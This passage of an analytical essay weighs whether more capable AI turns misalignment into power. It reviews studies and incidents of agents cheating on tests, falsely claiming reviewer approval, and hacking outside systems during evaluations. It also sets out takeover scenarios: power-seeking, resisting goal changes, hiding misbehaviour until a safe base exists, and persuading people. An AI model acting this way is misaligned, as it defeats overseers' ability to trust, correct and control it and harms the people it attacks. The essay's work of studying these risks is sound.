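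An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A low rate of cheating by a model working alone is therefore weak evidence about how a team of its copies would behave.

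### What training favours

Finished models differ in more than capability because developers build them differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of capability. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, partly avoided this problem by comparing versions of one model, OpenAI's o3, from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the behaviour the grader would reward more often than earlier versions did.

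Here the training appears to have increased the misalignment itself, which is a different effect from the one in premise 2. If the same training also makes a model more capable, the two effects could compound.

Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, offer a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that if the amount of computing stays fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 practice runs. If the runs are split evenly across ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets up to 1,000 chances to earn reward. With a thousand environments, it gets at most ten. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 runs in both cases. A habit of doing the task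 properly can too, so the prediction doesn't imply that varied training must produce models that cheat. A lot depends on how often the grader rewards something other than good work.

InternetUA mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low cheating rates, which suggests that developers can counteract at least the ordinary kinds of cheating.

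### Systematic and incoherent errors

Over-optimisation requires an agent that pushes steadily in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI errors are like that or are more like random blunders. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the consistent part of an AI's error, and *variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. Suppose someone asks an AI to set a thermostat to 20 degrees, and it chooses 21 half the time and 25 the other half. Its average is 23, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 4 and its error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31 per cent. A better AI chooses 20 half the time and 22 the other half. Its bias² and variance are both 1, so its error-incoherence is 50 per cent. The better AI has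 less of both kinds of error, but variance makes up a larger share of its total error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

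They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, a misaligned AI would be least likely to stick to a plan on long and difficult projects, where it could do the most harm. This is probably the best experimental evidence against the picture of AI as a single-minded optimiser.

The study by Hägele and colleagues has important limits. They found that combining several attempts or allowing more reasoning reduced incoherence, so developers who want reliable agents have ways to make the agents' errors more systematic. The models they tested are also far weaker than those of late 2026. And their method counts an error only when the model misses the target set by the test. In the programming tasks, the target was to pass a set of automatic checks, so code that passed by exploiting a loophole would not have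 counted as an error. They think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

### How often a model fails and how much harm each failure does

The expected harm from a model's misbehaviour is roughly

number of tasks × share of tasks on which it misbehaves × average harm per failure.

Gray Swan's cheating rate measures how often a model fails per task, but not how many tasks it is given or how much harm each failure does. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 79 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so if people gave both models the same number of tasks, Astra would do more harm overall only if its average failure were more than 79 times as harmful as Flash's. The harm from a failure can vary by much more than that. Passing a test with a hard-coded answer might waste an afternoon, while breaking into another company's computers could cost millions.

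The frequency of misbehaviour and its potential danger can also move in opposite directions. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and warned them that cheating would mean failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the test, which is potentially more dangerous. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a similar progression in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), from padding answers to altering tests and tools. They expect models to move along it as they become more capable. Part of the change surely comes from access to tools, though, because a chatbot without them cannot alter a test.

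Several of the worst known failures involved powerful models trying to pass a test. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's agents got loose in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI describes a model that was given a task made impossible by the testers' setup error. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests.

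These are the same two companies whose models cheat least in Gray Swan's comparison, although the models involved were earlier ones. The incidents don't prove that severity rises with capability, since testers give the most dangerous tasks to the strongest models. But a weaker model could hardly have done some of these things. Hacking ability is also improving quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17 per cent of its hard hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 39 per cent. As AISI points out, cheating could therefore have more serious consequences even if models didn't cheat more often.

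A few studies do grade severity. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. In some of these cases, an agent falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved its work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7 per cent as negligible, 38.1 per cent as minor, 17.1 per cent as significant and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about serious incidents than minor ones. Neither study compares severity between weaker and stronger models doing the same work.

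Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model's cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about its behaviour when the stakes are higher. This is a plausible reason to worry about the models at the bottom of Gray Swan's table. It is much riskier to infer that a model is safe with important tasks because it rarely cheats on ordinary ones.

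### What a direct test would measure

A direct test of amplification would keep the misalignment fixed and vary only the optimisation power. Pan and colleagues did this in their simulators, but no comparison of commercial models does, because each model has its own training and presumably its own misalignment. Researchers could instead train models of several sizes from one family on the same flawed reward, then use a method like that of Højmark and colleagues to check that the models were about equally inclined to follow it. The tasks would have to be hard for each model, so that a strong model would not look honest only because its tasks were easy to do honestly.

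The test would also have to leave room for serious harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, a test in which the worst outcome is a deleted file has a high floor. A simulated company or power grid, with customers, money and safety systems that the agent could damage, would have a much lower floor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. Researchers could plant shortcuts that range from harmless to disastrous, and record how often each model uses them and how much true value is lost. They should run every test with and without a simulated operator who can step in, because otherwise they could not tell whether the harm came from over-optimisation or from loss of correction.

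Rare severe failures would still be hard to measure. If a model completes n independent runs without a severe failure, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 at that confidence level, they would need about 30,000 such runs. A model that passed this test could still average up to 100 severe failures a day if people gave it a million similar tasks daily.

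## How greater capability could become greater power

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers could stop an agent at any time. Premise 3 of Bengio's argument implies that people might not be able to stop an AI far more capable than they are, because it could gain more power than they have. To gain that power, the AI would need a reason to seek it and a means of taking it from people who wanted to keep it.

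### Why a wrong objective could lead to power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties:

- They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- They make and carry out plans based on models of the world.
- Those models are accurate enough to show what the system could achieve by gaining power over people.

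Carlsmith's main hypothesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that if a system like this plans in pursuit of a wrong objective, by default it will sometimes seek power that its designers did not want it to have, because power is useful for almost any objective. More money, for example, would help both someone trying to cure malaria and someone trying to own the world's largest stamp collection. Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as having more options, since an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to a result it prefers.

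Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed several instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A stamp-collecting AI, for example, would have a reason to stop engineers from switching its goal to collecting coins, because the switch would lead it to collect fewer stamps. Correcting a capable AI's objective could therefore be much harder than correcting an ordinary program.

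Carlsmith gives a simple example from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with the blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp, but controlling it stopped the seekers from using it. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is unclear how much these agents planned, and that nobody was trying to train them not to grab things.

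Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objective, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity's whole future. The AI would be far more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted people's attempts to take control of the grid. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, in which the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

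A philosophical objection is that an agent need not pursue something just because it would be useful. Many shopkeepers would make more money if a rival's shop burned down, but hardly any consider arson. Carlsmith agrees that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. The grid AI might plan cleverly to supply its favourite town without ever considering a plan that involved gaining power. Training might even produce this habit, because developers would penalise any power-seeking they noticed.

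Carlsmith replies that training would have to remove one kind of plan from a system that understands how power works and would achieve more by using it. And developers can penalise only the behaviour they see. As Thaman suggested about cheating, training might suppress power-seeking only while an AI can get what it wants by ordinary means. The objection shows that power-seeking is not inevitable. How likely it is depends on how training changes the plans an AI considers, and nobody can yet say much about that for systems more capable than today's.

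Power is also worth seeking only if the attempt is likely enough to succeed. Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of achieving its objective if it does as it is told, a 90 per cent chance if it first gains control of a data centre, and no chance if it is caught trying. The attempt improves its odds only if its chance of not being caught is above 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. A weak AI would therefore do better to obey, while a stronger one with the same objective might do better to try for control. The weak AI's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how the stronger one would behave.

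Carlsmith's full argument has six premises. He multiplied his probabilities for them to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His estimate was about 5 per cent in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

### The view that intelligence is not power

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that people who warn about superintelligence often skip from better software to human helplessness. The comparison with gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do, illustrates powerlessness but does not identify which abilities would make people powerless. Brock also objects to treating intelligence as a substance that can be poured into a vessel "until it becomes our master". He wants anyone who makes the argument to say what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

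Brock also distinguishes an engineer's sense of a goal from a person's experience of having one. A machine's resistance to interruption doesn't prove that anything inside it fears death. This is true, but it doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that a system chooses actions that lead towards some outcome, as a chess engine does when it defends its king without fear of losing it.

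A related objection is that people succeed more because of culture than individual intellect. Each generation inherits tools, techniques and institutions that no single person could have invented. Carlsmith concedes much of this, writing that one person without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He also cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how people struggle when they cannot learn from a culture. The most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies. If the objection is right, a single extremely intelligent machine might be about as powerful as a genius on a desert island.

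However, as Carlsmith points out, AI systems can also form groups and use technology. An organisation of only AIs would be free of the limits of human ability and the influence of human values that hold back a corporation. AI models have also learned from human writing, so they start with a large share of what people know, but they do not inherit the property, legal standing and personal trust that make human knowledge effective. The point about culture is a good reason to focus less on how clever one AI is and more on how many there are, how well they work together and what they control.

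### Speed and numbers

Carlsmith, following Bostrom, compares the speed of brains and computer hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer chip can run about 2 billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres per second, and signals in an optical cable can travel about a million times faster. These ratios suggest that an AI could think much faster than a person. They do not mean that it thinks a million times faster, because the brain does an enormous number of things at once and an AI needs a great many cycles to produce a single word.

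Speed gives an AI power if it can finish something before anyone notices and reacts. Speed is much less useful when the AI has to wait for the rest of the world. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for something slow, such as concrete setting, faster thinking cannot make the whole project more than ten times faster.

Numbers may be more important. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need to be more intelligent than people to defeat them, because there could be so many. He assumes that the first AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer takes 10³⁰ calculations to train, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing that went into training could then run copies for

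10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

and since a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, this is about 317 million years of work. If the hardware took a year to train the AI, it could spend the next year running 317 million copies at once. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Both of Karnofsky's inputs are based on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing advanced AI would need, and both are very uncertain. Only their ratio affects the result, as the table below shows. The first row is Karnofsky's case, and the others are illustrative.

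| Calculations to train the AI | Calculations per second to run a copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 317,000 |

Even the number of copies in the last row would make a very large organisation. Karnofsky expects that number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

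The estimate is generous because it treats each copy as one more skilled worker. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so if one misunderstands a problem, the others may make the same mistake. Many jobs are also hard to divide among a million workers.

A bigger difficulty is that the copies would run on somebody else's computers, and the owner could switch them off. Karnofsky thinks they would behave well until they had a safe place to operate. They might persuade or pay people to rent property and servers for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its machines for something else. He presents this as speculation, and he assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate to do it. His arithmetic makes it plausible that AIs could rival people in number, but it is little help in judging whether they could keep the hardware they ran on. That depends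 partly on how long they would need people to build and maintain it.

### Coordination among copies

Bengio and colleagues list high communication bandwidth among the advantages that could make an AI superhuman even if it learned everything by imitating people. One copy of an AI could send another far more information than a person can convey in a meeting. Karnofsky thinks even ordinary methods of communication would be enough, since AIs could open email accounts and write to each other.

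Copies of an AI would also need compatible goals to work together. Carlsmith notes that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect and strengthen other agents, including its copies, if their objectives are similar enough to its own. Copies that all aim to increase the number of stamps in the world have this reason and can divide up the work. If each copy instead aims to get a high score for itself, the reason disappears and they are rivals, even though their programs are identical.

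Similarity also makes copies of an AI vulnerable. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, and a monitor that learns to recognise one copy's misbehaviour has a good chance of recognising it in all of them. A thousand copies might cooperate more reliably than a thousand human conspirators, any one of whom might have second thoughts, but a shared weakness could make all the copies fail at once.

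### Persuasion

An AI without hands could still get things done if it could persuade people to do them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a conversation about something else.

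| Persuader | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They showed no statistically significant improvement.

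The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one made about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

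In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had discussed something unrelated. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

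In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who hadn't agreed to hear an argument. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

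The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month and could easily be chance. The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points in the same vote.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. But this explains only part of the difference. Being in the group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received one because of the experiment was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.067 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention of a policy is probably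 much less persuasive than a sustained argument for it.

The secretly persuasive chatbot also made users slightly more likely to suspect that it was biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade users effectively without their noticing. However, they gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train the model to be more persuasive.

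These results are good evidence against the idea that an AI could quietly steer a whole population through casual conversation. They are less reassuring about an AI that needs help from only a few people, because it could have a long conversation with each of them. Persuasion can also work on people who notice it. Participants in the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them, and it changed their minds anyway. However, neither experiment asked anyone to break a law or betray an employer. Participants risked nothing by agreeing with a policy, and they could give away at most a pound.

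People who resist an AI's persuasion can also report it. Suppose that each person an AI approaches has a 1 per cent chance of helping it and a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. If one report is enough to get the AI shut down, its chance of finding a helper first is at most 1/11, or about 9 per cent, however many people it approaches. If people were as likely to help the AI as to report it, the limit would be 50 per cent. In this example, the AI's chance of success depends less on its average persuasiveness than on how likely people are to help it relative to how likely they are to report it.

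### Software, invention and robots

Of all the proposed advantages, skill with software probably comes closest to meeting Brock's demand, because someone who breaks into a computer can control it without the owner's agreement. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's scores on two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent and 30.3 per cent. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. It judges that the model's hacking ability reaches the "Critical" level in its own safety rules.

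An AI could use this ability to get money, secrets or more computers to run copies of itself. But as OpenAI points out, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. An intruder's control also lasts only until someone discovers it, unless the intruder can stop the owner from disconnecting the machine.

An AI would need further steps to turn an invention into power. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped to solve long-open problems. But a proof does not give anyone control over anything. Bostrom's list of an AI's possible "cognitive superpowers", which Karnofsky summarises, includes developing weapons that are cheap and quick to build but could overpower human armies. An AI that designed such weapons would still have to direct people or machines to build them.

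Current AI models are not very good at directing machines. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, each model had five practice attempts and could keep any notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

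The results varied widely by task. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Yet in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model managed to leave any laundry in the washing machine. Anthropic had earlier found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

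For now, an AI trying to keep factories or power stations running would have to rely on people. But robots are improving, and an AI that could hire or deceive enough people might not need robots. The power of a model that can hack a laundry company but not load its washing machines would depend on which abilities a conflict required.

### How far skill can make up for a disadvantage

If an AI came into conflict with people, it would probably begin with far fewer resources. Chess gives a rough measure of how far skill can make up for this, because a strong engine can compete without some of its pieces. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) holds that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence" and gives a missing queen as an example of a disadvantage that even superhuman ability could not overcome.

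Since then, engines have become much better at this kind of game. In November 2025, strong players at a club in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against the engine Leela, which started each game without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166, a little below master level. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from these results that a human would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at this speed if the engine gives up a rook, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, if it gives up a knight.

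In fast games the engine can give up even more. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Most of the games against titled players gave each side three minutes plus one second per move. Of the several grandmasters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, finished with a winning score, 20 to 14. The 2023 claim about the queen is therefore wrong for most players in fast games, though it may well hold for strong players who have time to think.

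Humans do much better against a stronger engine when they have more time to think. When the engine played blitz without a rook against some of the world's top 50 players, it performed at a rating of 2909, but in the slow games in Jerusalem it performed at only 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that humans play about 600 rating points better in slow games than in blitz, roughly the difference between a grandmaster and a good club player. People who can slow a conflict down may therefore need much less of a material advantage to win it.

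General skill was not enough to produce these results. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines, though far stronger than any person in normal chess, could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when playing without one of their pieces. Programmers made progress by training special networks for these games. Letting the engine examine more positions helped only up to a limit, which was about 800 per move when it played without a queen. Beyond that, it began to play like an ordinary engine, which is weaker at these games. This is probably because an ordinary engine chooses moves that work against perfect replies, while the special versions steer towards complicated positions in which people make mistakes. An AI in a weak position might likewise gain more from predicting people's mistakes than from greater general skill.

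Chess is a limited guide to real conflicts. Both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, whereas an AI would have to act on incomplete information, though it might also invent a weapon its opponents had never heard of. Even in chess, an engine with only its king left cannot checkmate anyone, however well it plays. An AI's prospects would likewise depend on the money, computers and access it had when the conflict began, and people decide much of that when they deploy it.

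## How people check the powerful among them

A person who wants to rule over everyone else faces all of them at once, and they can act together, whereas a chess engine faces one opponent at a time. Premise 4 of the argument relies on this. Bengio argues that a union of many weaker people, as in a democracy, can balance someone more powerful. This claim is about history as well as theory, and it has some very large exceptions.

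In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. The strongest person still has to sleep and eats food that others could poison. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, which makes it hard for anyone to rely on outwitting the rest.

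David Hume (1751), in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry*, imagined what would happen without this rough equality. In his example, people live among rational creatures too weak in body and mind to resist, or to make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment", however badly provoked. Hume thought people should treat such creatures gently out of humanity, but would not be bound by justice in dealing with them. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to give up whatever people wanted, and their only protection would be people's compassion and kindness. Hume thought animals were plainly in this position.

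Hume's example suggests that the strong will tend to take what they like from the weak once the weak cannot hurt them back. Bengio's argument relies only on this prediction, not on Hume's theory of justice. That theory is hard to accept, because most people would call it unjust, and not merely unkind, to rob a baby, who cannot resist either.

### How foraging bands restrain bullies

*Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* reports that in most primate species that live in groups with several adults of each sex, including chimpanzees, one male becomes dominant by beating the others in one-on-one fights. Nomadic hunter-gatherers have no such male. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes their small bands, which probably had at least thirty people in prehistoric times, as sharing the meat of large animals and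 tolerating very little leadership.

Boehm thinks people have the urge to dominate but also hate being dominated, so the rest of the band unites against anyone who tries to dominate the others. The target may be someone unusually strong, a gifted hunter or a shaman. Boehm calls this arrangement a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because the followers dominate their would-be leaders. The followers usually begin with social pressure and ostracism, which work partly because everyone knows about the harsher punishments. If these fail, they may expel the offender, beat him or, rarely, kill him.

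*Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) lists some of the killings. The !Kung of southern Africa have executed extremely aggressive men. Aborigines in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed men who tried to dominate them. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, one person can kill another by stealth, the first of Hobbes's two methods, at little risk. Boehm and colleagues note that a whole community can readily kill a man who has no bodyguards or loyal police.

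*Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) argues that lethal weapons and people's growing dependence on one another helped end rule by physical strength among early humans. Equality lasted until people began to accumulate material wealth, which made authoritarian leaders possible again. Boehm likewise found that hierarchy tends to develop after foragers settle in one place. A plausible reason is that settled people can store food, which a leader can use to support bodyguards.

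It is uncertain how common equality was in prehistory, because most of the evidence comes from recent foragers. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* mentions archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast. Bands are also bad at preventing some kinds of harm. Boehm reports that homicide is quite frequent among hunter-gatherers, usually because of male rivalry over women, and that someone who tries to mediate may be killed too. So although bands are good evidence that a small group can keep one person from ruling it, they are not good evidence that it can prevent serious damage by one person.

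### Why rulers depend on the people they rule

A king is harder to reach than a bully in a band of thirty, but he also needs more help. Around 1552, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why millions of people obey a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to spy, fight and grow food for him. La Boétie concluded that they did not need to attack him, because he would fall like a colossus without its pedestal if they stopped supporting him.

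Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that a ruler needs people who accept his authority, do skilled work, supply money and materials, and punish those who disobey. All of them could refuse, so a strike or a mutiny removes part of the ruler's power.

People who hold formal office also depend on the cooperation of others. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than nine in ten employees threatened to resign, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff. Refusing to cooperate can evidently keep a leader in power as well as remove one.

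### The coalition condition

Hobbes saw that safety in numbers is relative. How many people a group needs depends on the enemy it fears, he wrote, and even a very large group cannot protect its members if each of them follows his own judgement. One can put both points in a single condition. Suppose there are N weaker people, each with power w, and a share c of them acts together against an opponent with power S. They can check the opponent if

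cNw > S.

Suppose one man in a band of thirty is three times as strong as anyone else. If each of the other 29 has a power of 1, then N = 29, w = 1 and S = 3, so c must be more than 3/29, or about 10 per cent. Three people would only match him, so the others need four. If he has two loyal brothers of ordinary strength, S rises to 5 and N falls to 27, so the others need six people, or 22 per cent of the remaining 27.

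Weapons further reduce the number of people needed to beat the strong man. If a spear adds 5 to everyone's power, he has 8 and the others have 6 each, so any two of them can beat him. One explanation for why lethal weapons favoured equality is that they made everyone more dangerous while making the strong man's muscles matter less.

The same four people are a smaller share of a larger group, about one in 750 in a town of 3,000. A person's own strength or cleverness therefore counts for very little in a large society, unless it attracts followers or gives that person control of something powerful.

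The check fails if S is at least as large as Nw, because no value of c is then high enough. A man thirty times as strong as anyone else could defeat the other 29 even if they were brave and organised enough to all attack him. They would be in the position of Hume's helpless creatures.

The condition is crude because it treats power as a single quantity and assumes that people's power adds up. Four people can't combine their strength, for example, in a passage wide enough for only one. But the condition helps distinguish two ways the check can fail. The stronger party may be too strong for everyone together, or too few people may act.

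### Why too few people act

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people may fail to act together even when all of them would gain. If a revolt succeeds, the people who stayed at home benefit too, so a self-interested person will be tempted to let others take the risks. This is known as the *free-rider problem*.

For example, suppose that freedom would be worth £50,000 to each person, and that joining a revolt carries a risk of arrest as bad as losing £500. A self-interested person gains by joining only if doing so raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. In a band where four people are enough for a revolt to succeed, one more person might easily make that much difference. In a country of 10 million, one more protester might raise the chance by one in 100,000, which is worth 50 pence to that person, so nobody revolts if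 everyone reasons like this.

Yet people do revolt. Gintis and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, nobody would vote in a large election. They also cite experiments with the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept a single dollar. In experiments in more than 30 countries, responders often rejected offers below a quarter of the total, apparently because they would rather lose money than let someone treat them unfairly.

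This willingness varies between cultures. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, almost three-quarters of offers were for a quarter of the money or less, and responders rejected only one offer in 70. The experiments are also weak evidence of what people will do when resistance could get them killed. They show that Olson's problem does not always prevent collective action, but a ruler can make the problem worse by making it more dangerous to join.

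Even people who are willing to take part may wait until they know that others will. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the example of a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot regardless. Another will join in if at least one person is rioting, a third if at least two are, and so on up to 99. The first rioter brings in the second, the second brings in the third, and soon everyone is rioting. But if the person who needs to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person riots alone. The two crowds differ by only one person, but c, the share of people who take part, is 100 per cent in one and 1 per cent in the other.

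People can solve this problem if they can find out what others think. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) simulates selfish individuals who want to dominate others and resent being dominated. At first they form a hierarchy. As their capacity for language grows, gossip lets the resentful ones form coalitions against whoever is on top, until the whole group suddenly becomes dominant. The model shows only that this could have happened, but real regimes also tend to look secure until shortly before they fall. Censorship and informers help a ruler because they keep people from learning how many others share their resentment.

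### The record of mass resistance

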